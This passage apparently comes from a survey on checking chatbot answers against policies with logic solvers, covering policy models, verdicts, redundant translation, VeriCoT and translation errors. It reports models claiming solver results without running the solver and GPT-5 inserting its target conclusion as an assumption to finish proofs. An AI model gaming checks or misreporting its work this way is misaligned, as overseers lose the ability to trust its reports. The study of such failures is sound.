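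Other problems came from ambiguities in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund if departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who waited and flew qualify. Elsewhere the document explicitly requires that the passenger did not fly, so a reader could argue either way about whether that condition applies here. The policy is also unclear about what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

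The revision took several person-hours, with the following results:

| | Without human review | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 11 of 44 (25.0%) | 20 of 44 (45.5%) |
| Wrong or incomplete answers approved | 2 of 18 (11.1%) | 0 of 18 |

(The paper gives the 11.1% as 8.7%, which does not fit its own counts.)

The improvement in recall is large, although the checker still failed to approve more than half of the right answers. The fall from two wrong approvals to none is much weaker evidence. A checker that approves 15% of wrong or incomplete answers would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of 18. The reviewer had also used some of the tests while revising the rules, and only about a third were held out. If the same share of the wrong and incomplete answers was held out, only six of them were new, and no errors in six tests is compatible with a true error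 rate of almost 40%. A few hours of review can therefore make a policy model much more useful, but this case has too few new tests to show that the reviewed model is safe.

### Other ways to write the rules

Experts can instead write the rules by hand. The British Nationality Act project did this in Prolog, where exceptions caused trouble because the program treated unknown facts as false. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, was designed around the way statutes state a general rule and then add exceptions. Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, explain how it works. A general rule has a condition, a result and a list of exceptions, and there are four possible outcomes:

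- If exactly one exception applies, its result replaces the general one.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict.
- If no exception applies and the general condition is true, the general result stands.
- If no exception applies and the general condition is false, the program reports a gap.

In the Ryanair case, denied boarding would be an exception to the rule about passengers who did not travel, so the passenger would get the refund without any change to the general rule. If a passenger was denied boarding and also had a death in the family, two exceptions would apply and the program would report a conflict, even though both lead to a refund. The programmer would then have to find out how the exceptions relate.

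The main argument for coding by hand is that somebody has to think about every clause. According to Heydari and Leowald, work on Catala exposed a bug in the software that France's family benefits agency uses to calculate payments. The drawback is that hand-coding takes a lot of skilled labour, because it requires knowledge of both law and programming. The section on tax and financial compliance covers tests with hand-coded tax statutes.

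Language models can also write Catala. Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment on French tax law in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's output was syntactically valid. They propose passing such code to a verifier that checks, among other things, whether each operation applies to the right kind of object. A rule with the wrong age limit could pass that check, so somebody still has to compare the code with the law. As a compromise, experts can choose the variables and a model can write the rules. Amazon's product allows this by letting customers define the variables before they import a document, according to AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*.

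*PolicyLLM*, a system from 2026, turns policies into decision graphs, in which each point tests a condition and the result determines which condition comes next. The system validates the graphs with Z3, applies them to a language model's output and records every decision in a log. It links each log entry cryptographically to the one before, so that later tampering is detectable. A graph suits auditors because they can follow a single path from the facts to the verdict. Exceptions remain a problem, though. A refund graph, for example, would have to check for denied boarding before refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel.

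On a test of policy compliance, *PolicyLLM* had the highest recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods, though it still made many errors. It produced no unsupported claims on a separate test, but its developers describe this as a result for that benchmark, not a guarantee.

Two other systems, like Logitext, leave more of the policy in ordinary language. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reviews confidentiality agreements by asking a language model narrow true-or-false questions about the text and then using fixed logic to combine the answers. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) compiles a policy into a program that combines judgements by small models with ordinary code, and improves the program by searching for examples on which it and the policy disagree. These designs suit policies full of terms that are hard to define exactly, but their verdicts depend on more neural judgements, so a proof covers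 less of the reasoning behind them.

### Who can settle an ambiguity

Neither a solver nor a language model can decide whether Ryanair refunds passengers who flew after a five-hour delay. Bayless and colleagues argue that only people with authority can say what a policy's authors intended. For a company's own policy, those people are normally in the department responsible for it, which can also correct the published text. The engineer who maintains the checker may be able to choose a reading but has no authority to make it company policy.

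If a customer sues, a court may read the same clause differently from the department, and a company cannot settle the meaning of a statute. Heydari and Leowald discuss the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly bans cars, but it is uncertain whether it bans a motorized scooter. Suppose a court has already ruled that mopeds are banned because the danger their speed poses to pedestrians outweighs their recreational use. A later court would have to ban an equally fast scooter too. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so whether the rule bans it remains open.

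The policy model can leave a question open if nobody has settled it. For the delay clause, a programmer could add a yes-or-no variable, FlownPassengersQualify, without giving it a value. The rule would then be that a refund is due if the delay is at least five hours and either the passenger did not travel or FlownPassengersQualify is true. After such a delay, the solver can prove that a passenger who did not travel is due a refund, provided that the general rule has an exception for long delays. For a passenger who flew, it can prove neither that a refund is due nor that it isn't, so a person can take over.

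Software that clarifies wording can settle such questions by accident. One of Amazon's automatic repairs rewrites vague variable descriptions. In AWS's example, it changes "How long the employee has worked in months" to the number of *complete* months of *continuous* employment. The new description is easier to translate consistently, but it may exclude someone who left the company and came back. Unless the source document requires continuous employment, the change alters who qualifies for leave, so it should be approved by someone who can make that decision.

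### When the rules change

A policy model doesn't update automatically when its source document changes. Amazon's customers edit a draft and then save numbered versions that nobody can alter. A checker deployed with version 3 will keep using it until somebody replaces it, even if the company changed the policy months ago. This protects the live system from half-finished edits, but somebody has to watch the source for changes.

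Adding the new text to the old model can be worse than leaving the model unchanged, because the mistake is hard to see. Suppose a company used to grant leave after six months of service and now requires twelve. If the model contains both "more than six months, so eligible" and "more than twelve months, so eligible", the rules do not contradict each other, so a search for conflicts will find nothing. The solver will still prove that an employee with eight months of service is eligible. AWS therefore provides separate procedures for adding a document and for revising a policy after its source has changed. The tests need revising too, since an automatic repair made to pass an outdated test could bring back the old rule.

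Catala makes some changes easier because people can add a new exception without rewriting the general rule. With any method, the company still needs to keep old versions of the rules and choose between versions by the date of the flight, not the date of the question. If the rules changed in April and a customer asks in June about a flight taken in March, the old version applies.

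## Translating an answer into logic and running the solver

Once a company has a policy model, a second program, such as the Answer Verifier built by Bayless and colleagues, can test a chatbot's answers against it. Language models translate the question and answer into formulas, and Z3 tests them against the rules. AWS describes only the Z3 step as mathematically sound. If customers are sure of their rules but a verdict looks wrong, AWS advises them to look for the mistake in the translation.

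### Premises and conclusions

The translating models have to use the policy model's own variables, because otherwise no rule would apply to the claims. They write one or more pairs, each made up of premises and a conclusion. In an example from AWS, a full-time employee who has worked for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. The facts in the question become the premises and the reply becomes the conclusion:

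Premises: isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 18

Conclusion: eligibleForParentalLeave = true

Answers can contain premises too. The sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50 and the conclusion isEntryAllowed.

The solver treats every premise as true. Suppose a chatbot writes "since you have worked here for 18 months, you qualify" to an employee who never mentioned their length of service. The checker will approve the conclusion even if the chatbot made up the 18 months. If the employee had mentioned eight months, the checker would detect the contradiction between the two premises.

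A translation can also confuse premises with conclusions. If it made "you are eligible" both a premise and the conclusion, the conclusion would follow from itself, whatever the rules were. The Answer Verifier adds a warning when premises or conclusions are always true or always false regardless of the policy, which may catch some of these mistakes.

### The test for each verdict

M stands for the rules of the policy model, P for the premises and C for the conclusion. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail".

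| Verdict | Test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premises contradict the rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The conclusion must be false |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P ⊭ C and M ∧ P ⊭ ¬C | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The conclusion must be true |

Three searches are enough to tell these verdicts apart. The solver looks first for values that satisfy M and P, then for values that satisfy M, P and C, and then for values that satisfy M, P and ¬C. If the first search fails, the verdict is Impossible. If only the second fails, it is Invalid, and if only the third fails, it is Valid. If all three succeed, it is Satisfiable.

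Suppose a policy model has just two rules: full-time employees with more than 12 months of service are eligible for parental leave, and months of service can't be negative.

| Facts about a full-time employee | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months of service | Eligible | Valid |
| 18 months of service | Not eligible | Invalid |
| 8 months of service | Eligible | Satisfiable |
| Starts in three months, translated as tenureMonths = −3 | Eligible | Impossible |

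The third answer gets only a Satisfiable verdict because the policy, like AWS's merged leave rule, doesn't exclude newcomers. An answer of "not eligible" would get the same verdict.

Three more verdicts cover cases that never reach these tests. "No translations" means the models could not express the text with the policy's variables, for example because a customer asked a leave-policy chatbot about the weather. "Too complex" means the text or its translation was too long. "Translation ambiguous" means the models disagreed about what the text meant.

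An answer with several claims gets several verdicts, and the overall result is the worst of them. AWS ranks them, from worst to best, as Ambiguous, Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable and Valid. The ranking does not include "No translations", so software that reads only the overall result could miss an unchecked part of the answer. In an AWS example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is fake, the claim may come out as Valid. The checker will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but somebody has to look at that list.

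The solver also returns evidence for its verdict. For a Valid or Invalid claim, this includes the rules that prove or disprove it. For a Satisfiable claim, it includes one case where the claim is true and one where it is false. Bayless and colleagues point out that an outsider with a theorem prover could use this evidence to derive the verdict again.

### Why contradictory premises come first

The order of the tests matters for the employee who starts in three months. One rule requires tenureMonths to be at least 0, but the premise sets it to −3, so no case satisfies both. As with the airline's contradictory fare rules, a checker that skipped the first search would approve both "eligible" and "not eligible".

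A contradiction entails every statement, which logicians call the principle of explosion. To see why, suppose that A is both true and false, and let C be any claim. Since A is true, "A or C" is true. But A is also false, so C must be true.

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, take the same precaution when they use Z3 to test reasoning that people wrote. They check separately whether the premises behind each step can all be true together. If the premises can't, the step does not count as supported, even though the solver can prove it.

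According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, an Impossible verdict can come from a contradiction in the premises or in the policy's own rules, so it doesn't show whether the answer is right or wrong. The case of the passenger whom Ryanair denied boarding got this verdict because the policy model encoded an exception as a conflicting rule. AWS recommends checking the customer's text for a contradiction first, then the rules.

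### Can the senior afford the park?

The park policy that Bayless and colleagues use as their main example has these rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission with credits worth $1 each. Credits come in units of five, and each unit costs $3.
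- Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot answers that $35.40 is not enough.

Without credits, the visit costs (50 × 0.75 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75, which is 35 cents over budget. With credits, the discount falls to 25% and the fee before tax rises to 50 × 0.75 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. Half of that is about $19.06, so the visitor can use up to 15 credits. These cost $9 and leave $23.125 to pay in cash. The visitor spends $32.125 before tax and 32.125 × 1.10 = $35.34 after tax, which is six cents under budget.

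| Credits used | Fee before tax | Price of credits | Rest in cash | Total with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $32.50 | $0 | $32.50 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $38.125 | $3 | $33.125 | $39.74 |
| 10 | $38.125 | $6 | $28.125 | $37.54 |
| 15 | $38.125 | $9 | $23.125 | $35.34 |

The solution is easy to miss because buying a few credits makes the visit more expensive. Both Claude models that approved the chatbot's answer missed it. Sonnet 3.7 dismissed credits because of the smaller discount and the cost of buying them, and Opus 4.1 concluded that they would raise the price, but neither calculated the total with credits.

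The Answer Verifier translates the exchange as follows:

Premise: (and (= ageClass SENIOR) isLowSeason (= totalAdmissionFund 35.4))

Conclusion: (not isEntryAllowed)

Z3 finds a case with three units of credit in which the visitor gets in and a case with no credits in which the visitor doesn't. The verdict is Satisfiable, so the checker does not approve the answer. (The first case includes a cash amount of $23.181 instead of $23.125. This appears to be the cash available rather than the cash due, since 35.40 / 1.10 − 9 = 23.18.)

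The policy is unclear about whether "final admission" includes tax, but the verdict is the same either way. If tax is included, the visitor could use 20 credits and would pay only $33.14 in total.

A person would call the chatbot's answer false, not undecided, because "Can I visit?" means "Is there *any* way of paying that works?" The policy model can't express "some", so isEntryAllowed is true or false only for a particular number of credits. The correct answer, "Yes, $35.40 is enough", would therefore also be Satisfiable, since the visitor can't get in without credits. To be Valid, an answer would have to mention the credits, for example "Yes, if you buy 15 credits". The two cases that Z3 returns show which detail is missing.

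### Translating the same text three times

A language model may mistranslate a text once and get it right the next time. Bayless and colleagues therefore use what they call redundant translation, in which three models translate each exchange independently and the solver is used to compare the results.

The solver treats each translation as a set of claims of the form "if P, then C". For every claim, it counts the translations that support it and divides by the number of translations. The result is the claim's confidence score. A translation supports the claim "if P, then C" if it meets two conditions:

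1. It entails "if P, then C".
2. It does not entail ¬P.

Because of the first condition, two translations can agree even if they look different, for example if they list the premises in a different order. A general claim also supports a narrower one. Suppose one model writes "if tenureMonths ≥ 24, then eligible" and the other two write "if tenureMonths = 24, then eligible". All three translations support the narrower claim, so its confidence is 3/3. Only the first translation supports the general claim, so the general claim's confidence is 1/3.

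The second condition guards against contradictions within a translation. If a model wrote both "if the visitor is a senior, the fee is $20" and "if the visitor is a senior, the fee is $30", together they would entail that the visitor is not a senior. Without the second condition, this translation would support every claim about seniors.

Singh and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They generate three candidate formulas for a claim and count two as equal only if each entails the other. But their system accepts a formula if just two of the three candidates match.

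#### When one model disagrees

If all three models translate the park exchange identically, the claim has a confidence of 3/3. If one of them writes the conclusion as isEntryAllowed instead of (not isEntryAllowed), the checker has two claims, the original with a confidence of 2/3 and its opposite with 1/3. By default it requires 3/3, so it reports the translation as ambiguous and returns both versions, along with a case in which one is true and the other false.

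A company can lower the threshold to 2/3. The solver would then test the majority's version and return Satisfiable, as before. According to AWS, however, a claim below the threshold still produces an extra "ambiguous" finding, which becomes the overall result because it is the worst verdict. An application therefore has to read the individual findings to benefit from the lower threshold.

A lower threshold also lets a wrong majority prevail. If two models omit a "not" and the third includes it, the wrong translation has a confidence of 2/3. Requiring all three to agree prevents this, but the checker then rejects many more correct answers (the section on measuring checkers gives the rates). Three translations also take more computation than one. Bayless and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds per exchange.

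#### Why shared errors survive

If three models each mistranslated 10% of answers and their mistakes were independent, all three would mistranslate only one answer in a thousand, and they would agree on the same wrong formula even less often. But if they always made the same mistakes, one answer in ten would have a wrong translation with a confidence of 3/3.

Real models are somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. The overlap tended to be greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Using more accurate models as translators may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but make the remaining ones more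 likely to match.

The models' errors overlapped even more in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Agreement among a single model's repeated answers is no safer as a sign that they are correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers per question from various models. In one set of results on difficult science questions, the repeated answers agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

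These tests probably overstate the problem for translation. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, but a formula can be wrong in countless ways, so two models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. Many mistakes have a common cause, however, because all three translators read the same text and variable descriptions. If a description omits the unit, all three could turn "2 years" into 2 months. The two Claude judges are an example of a shared cause, since they dismissed the credits for much the same reason. Three models from one developer are therefore a poor choice for redundant translation, and even three unrelated models can't make up for a vague description.

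### VeriCoT: checking an argument step by step

The Answer Verifier tests the claims in an answer but not the reasoning that led to them. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks this chain one step at a time. Several of these researchers, including Bayless, also worked on the Answer Verifier. VeriCoT doesn't need a policy model because it creates its variables and collects its premises as it goes.

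A language model translates each step in turn into a formula, and Z3 checks it against everything established so far. If the step contradicts any of this, VeriCoT records an error. If the step already follows, VeriCoT accepts it. Otherwise a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common knowledge. The system translates these premises too, discards any that contradict what is already established, and tests whether the step now follows.

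In the researchers' example, a document grants benefits to children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

| Step in the chain of thought | What supports it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common knowledge |
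| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies | Document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | The statements above | Earlier steps |

The third step uses a different age from the document but still follows from it, since everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21. A simple comparison of the two texts might have flagged the difference.

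Feng and colleagues also consider changing the second step to "Charlie is at most 15". They expect a contradiction, but there is none, because the premise sets an upper limit of 18 and an age of 14 satisfies both limits. The solver would find that the step does not follow, so VeriCoT should report it as ungrounded, its term for a step without sufficient support. The system would reject the step either way, but anyone correcting it needs to know the right reason.

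#### Three failures and a hollow success

Feng and colleagues give a real example of each kind of failure. In one chain of thought, a model first wrote that connexin hemichannels (channels in cell membranes) admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and later that they admit large drug molecules. VeriCoT added the premise that such drugs weigh more than 1,000 daltons and found a contradiction.

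Another chain, about American tax law, included the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT could not translate this because its logic cannot express possibility. The answer didn't depend on the remark, so the model could remove it.

The third chain solved a puzzle about animals. One step assumed that the only animal that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger. VeriCoT labeled this assumption ungrounded, but it was false, because in the puzzle the rabbit eats the dog.

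The later steps of that chain passed, but for a poor reason. One of them concluded that the mouse is big because the tiger visits it and any visit to the mouse makes it big. VeriCoT translated this sentence as a single conditional: if the tiger visits the mouse, and any visit to the mouse makes it big, then the mouse is big. The conditional is true whatever the facts are, so the solver could prove it without any premises. The proof shows that the inference is valid, but not that the mouse is big. The formula for the last step, meant to establish that the mouse visits the rabbit, has the same defect. The Answer Verifier's warning about statements that are always true would be useful here.

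#### Results on three datasets

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of artificial logic puzzles. The questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, are about American tax law. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with abstracts of research papers as sources. The second-to-last column is calculated from the researchers' other figures.

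| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| LegalBench (tax) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |

On ProofWriter, passing the check is strong evidence that the answer is right. On the other two datasets, the evidence is much weaker. Only about 56 tax answers and 86 biomedical answers passed, so differences of eight and four percentage points could easily be due to chance. Feng and colleagues describe VeriCoT as a strong predictor of correct answers, but only the ProofWriter results clearly support this. Answer correctness is also an indirect measure of valid reasoning, because a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning or a wrong one through valid reasoning from a false premise.

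VeriCoT's advantage over simpler methods is mainly in coverage. A method that translated the steps directly into solver code passed only 4.8% of the tax answers, although 94.1% of those it passed were correct. When the researchers stopped VeriCoT from generating premises, it passed 3.3% of the chains on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on the tax questions. Most chains of thought therefore rely on premises that they don't state.

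The quality of the added premises is therefore crucial, and a language model writes them. A model judge rated 93.5% of the premises taken from the tax documents as supported by them, but only 83.9% of those from common knowledge as acceptable. A bad premise is particularly dangerous in law, because a model trying to make a step follow might add the assumption that the parties dispute. VeriCoT does list its premises in plain English, so a lawyer could read them and object. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system can prove only that the formulas follow from these premises, not that the premises or the original reasoning are correct.

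#### Finding out why a step failed

People leave gaps in their reasoning too. Ansari and Liza examined 386 human-written solutions to logic problems that cited premises for every step. A language model translated the steps, and Z3 could not derive 230 of them from the cited premises. With all the problem's premises supplied, 191 of these steps did follow, so the writers had usually just cited too few. The researchers checked the remaining 39 by hand and found 21 errors in human reasoning, 11 in translation and 7 in the dataset's annotations.

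They also checked the translations of 50 randomly chosen steps that had passed, and 46 were faithful. In the other four, the solver had proved something other than what the person wrote.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate reasoning errors from translation errors automatically. A language model writes two Prolog versions of each step, one translated directly and the other translated after the model restates the step more strictly to bring out hidden assumptions. If the two versions differ widely, or if a failure disappears after a small change that is consistent with the text, the system attributes the problem to translation.

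SymDiag accepts a chain of thought if all its steps pass in at least one of the approved versions. The Answer Verifier, by default, withholds approval if even one translation differs from the others. SymDiag's rule makes sense for a tool meant to help a model repair its reasoning, because it avoids attributing a translator's mistake to the model. It would be risky as a final check on an answer, since one mistranslation could let bad reasoning pass.

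## How translation from text to logic goes wrong

A mistranslated rule can make a checker approve a wrong answer, reject a right one, or do both. Suppose a sales contract contains this clause: "The seller must refund goods that the buyer returns within 30 days of delivery, unless the seller made them to order or the buyer broke the seal. No other refunds are due." Let days be the number of days between delivery and return, and let custom, opened and refund be yes-or-no variables. The right formula is:

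refund = (days ≤ 30) and not (custom or opened)

A buyer returns a standard product after 10 days with the seal broken, so no refund is due. The table gives the solver's verdicts on a wrong answer and a right one under the correct formula and three faulty ones.

| Error | Formula | "A refund is due" (wrong) | "No refund is due" (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | refund = (days ≤ 30) and not (custom or opened) | Invalid | Valid |
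| Dropped exception | refund = (days ≤ 30) and not custom | Valid | Invalid |
| "And" for "or" | refund = (days ≤ 30) and not (custom and opened) | Valid | Invalid |
| Two names for one concept | refund = (days ≤ 30) and not (custom or sealBroken) | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |

Dropping the exception from the translation reverses both verdicts. Writing "and" instead of "or" also reverses them, because the buyer then loses the refund only if the goods are both made to order and opened. If the rule and the premise use different names for the broken seal, the premise that "opened" is true has no effect on the rule, and the solver can't prove or disprove either answer.

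All four formulas run without an error message, and testing them on a different buyer's case might not have exposed the faults. If the goods had been made to order and the seal had been intact, only the formula with the wrong "and" would have given wrong verdicts.

### The main kinds of error

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not run | A yes-or-no variable compared with 30 | Error message |
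| Two names for one concept | opened and sealBroken | Satisfiable instead of a definite verdict |
| Missing predicate (a property or relation) | No variable for the seal | Part of the text stays untranslated |
| Dropped exception | Refunds for opened goods | Definite but wrong verdict |
| "And" and "or" confused | Only goods both made to order and opened are excluded | Wrong verdict in some cases |
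| "May" read as "must" | The buyer has to return the goods | An option becomes a duty |
| Wrong scope | One director's signature is enough, instead of all | Wrong verdict in some cases |
| Wrong time limit | 30 days from the order, not the delivery | Wrong verdict near the deadline |
| Unstated assumption left out | Nothing connects "toaster" with "goods" | Satisfiable |
| Invented assumption | Every buyer has a receipt | Valid without support in the text |

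Code that does not run is the easiest error to notice. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) lists typical cases, such as unmatched parentheses or a missing "for all", which a program that reads formulas will reject. These errors are still common in some settings. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), which tested models on contracts, even the best model, Claude, made errors in its solver code in about a quarter of cases, mostly by mixing types. (Some models also reported solver results without running the solver, as the section on contracts and statutes describes.)

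Translation errors are harder to find when the resulting code runs. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes legal rules that a model from January 2024 had turned into code. When the model made up a function called ValidLicenseQ, the code failed immediately. Three other translations ran and looked plausible, and their errors were found only during work on the paper.

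#### Lost phrases and half-translated rules

The most detailed count of such errors outside mathematics comes from software requirements. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 requirements to six models, five times each. Linear temporal logic has symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". About three quarters of the 450 formulas were right, and the best model, GPT 5.2, got 83% right. The researchers read every formula and recorded what was wrong with the others, sometimes finding several errors in one:

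| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Phrase left out | 32 |
| Badly formulated variable | 29 |
| Formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 |
| Missing time operator | 18 |
| Variable defined but not used | 12 |
| Variable written in the negative | 8 |
| Implication that the requirement does not contain | 7 |
| Wrong operator | 6 |
| Wrong syntax | 2 |

The hardest requirement was short. It allowed a manual override except during two special conditions, and only 17% of the translations were right. A typical wrong one was:

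G((a & !e & !h) -> Xp)

Here G means "always", X means "at the next step", and the exclamation mark means "not". The letter a stands for automatic mode, e and h for the special conditions, and p for permission to override. The formula permits an override when neither condition holds, but it never forbids one. If e is true, the part before the arrow is false, which makes the whole implication true whether or not p is. A control system that allowed overrides during a forbidden condition would still satisfy the formula. The translation also needs G((e | h) -> !p), where the vertical bar means "or".

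This error would be less dangerous in checking answers than in testing the control system. If a chatbot wrongly said that an override was permitted during condition e, the solver would return Satisfiable instead of Invalid, so the checker would still not approve the answer.

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, found the same omission in translations of the Australian code on consumer protection in telecommunications. The code forbids a supplier to close a complaint except in certain cases, such as when the consumer agrees. One translation listed these exceptions but left out the general prohibition. Others joined alternatives with "and", or added conditions that the rule did not need. With an early version of the prompt, a model also wrote that the supplier *must*, rather than *may*, close a complaint if the consumer agrees. This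 error did not recur after the researchers improved the prompt.

Even a translation that includes every exception can fail when rules conflict. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a study of traffic rules in Prolog, models captured many "unless" clauses but did not consistently establish which rule takes priority, for example when an emergency rule overrides an ordinary one. In *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), GPT-4o missed references to other provisions, as well as conditions, exceptions and whole clauses. Round-trip tests, which the next section covers, have also identified statutory rules that are hard to translate.

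#### Names, scope and time

When a translation gives one concept two names, the checker is usually less able to reach a definite answer. *LOGICPO* (2025) identifies inconsistent names and the loss of a single formula as two ways a problem with a definite answer ends up as "Uncertain". Newcomb and Ochoa noticed a variant in which models created separate variables for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" instead of negating the first. Unless a rule links the two variables, the solver allows both to be true at once.

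Scope errors are more likely to produce a definite wrong verdict. Compare two formulas, where ∀x means "for every director x":

(∀x Signs(x)) → Bound

∀x (Signs(x) → Bound)

Two formulas can differ only in the position of a bracket, yet under one the company is bound if all its directors sign, while under the other one signature is enough. Sometimes the text itself is ambiguous. For example, "the directors may sign for the company" could mean each of them alone or all of them together. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) found that models given sentences with this kind of ambiguity often merged the two readings or returned only one.

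Swapping the order of "every" and "some" can also make a statement trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set has a highest point. With the quantifiers in the wrong order, the formula requires only that for every point there is a point at least as high, which is always true because each point is as high as itself. Amazon's policy models contain no "all" or "some", but a language model can still make a scope error by choosing the wrong variable, such as anyDirectorSigned instead of allDirectorsSigned.

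Translating deadlines into logic can go wrong in several ways. The smaller models in *Time as Structure* (2026) counted from the wrong event, miscounted by a day or made up missing dates. One reached the right deadline only because two errors cancelled each other out. The strongest model avoided most arithmetic errors. However, all four models disagreed with a tribunal in the same way about the extent of one continuing act, which made a difference of 206 days. Translating such a case three times and comparing the results would not have revealed the problem.

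#### Invented assumptions

In *Know Your Limits*, models added assumptions that were not in the contracts, such as obligations that continue after a contract ends. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, investigated when this happens. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems from everyday English into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In one experiment, the model first translated the premises and the conclusion, then had to prove the conclusion without changing the translation.

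GPT-5 added assumptions during the proof in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, the added assumption was the conclusion GPT-5 was supposed to prove. This tended to happen after a first attempt at a proof had failed. A simple comparison of the translation and proof stages exposes these additions.

DeepSeek-R1 added an assumption only once, but it mistranslated premises at the first stage, an error that is harder to detect. In a related experiment, where it translated and proved in one pass, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and a model judge missed the change.

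In Bayless and colleagues' checker, Z3 does the proving, so the translating model is not asked to change its translation to make a failed proof succeed. A developer would remove this protection by sending each Satisfiable verdict back to the model and asking for a better translation.

### Which errors let wrong answers through

A translation error can cause a false alarm, which is a failure to approve a right answer, or a false approval, which is more serious because it lets a wrong answer through. Which one occurs depends largely on whether the error makes a formula stronger or weaker. Formula A is stronger than formula B if A entails B but B does not entail A. For example, "If the buyer returns the goods within 30 days, a refund is due" is stronger than the same rule with an exception for broken seals, because it requires a refund in more cases.

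An SMT solver can never prove less after somebody adds an assumption, and it can never prove more after somebody removes one. (Prolog can, because it treats whatever it can't prove as false.)

| Effect of the error | Typical cause | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules or premises too weak | Lost rule, two names, missing assumption | False alarm |
| Rules or premises too strong | Dropped exception, invented assumption | False approval |
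| Conclusion too strong | "May" read as "must" | False alarm |
| Conclusion too weak | "Must" read as "may" | False approval |

Losing an entire rule therefore weakens a policy model, but losing a condition within a rule strengthens it. Mistranslating "or" as "and" can do either. In the sales contract, it narrows the exception and so makes the refund rule too strong. In a rule such as "a refund is due if the goods are late or damaged", it makes the rule too weak. Rules that are too strong can also cause false alarms, as the right answer about the broken seal shows.

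### Why wrong answers must stay wrong

A translation from text to logic has to turn correct statements into true formulas and wrong statements into false ones, so it must preserve even obvious mistakes. Someone translating a letter may reasonably change "30 February" to "28 February", but the same correction in a checker would prevent the solver from detecting the error.

Error induction turns correct text into a false formula, while silent correction turns incorrect text into a true one, which hides the error. Semantic drift is the broader term for any change of meaning, including changes that leave a true statement true.

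Suppose the seller's chatbot tells a buyer with unopened standard goods that refunds are available for 60 days. If the translating model writes the more familiar "30 days", it has silently corrected the answer, and the checker will approve the chatbot's wrong answer. If the chatbot correctly promises 30 days and the model writes 300, the model has induced an error. If the model writes 20 instead, the formula means something different but the verdict is still Valid, because the contract does grant refunds within 20 days.

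Revising a translation until the formula runs can silently correct mistakes in the original text. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged its translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions did not match. Lean rejected the faulty statement, and the system revised its translation until it had fixed the mistake.

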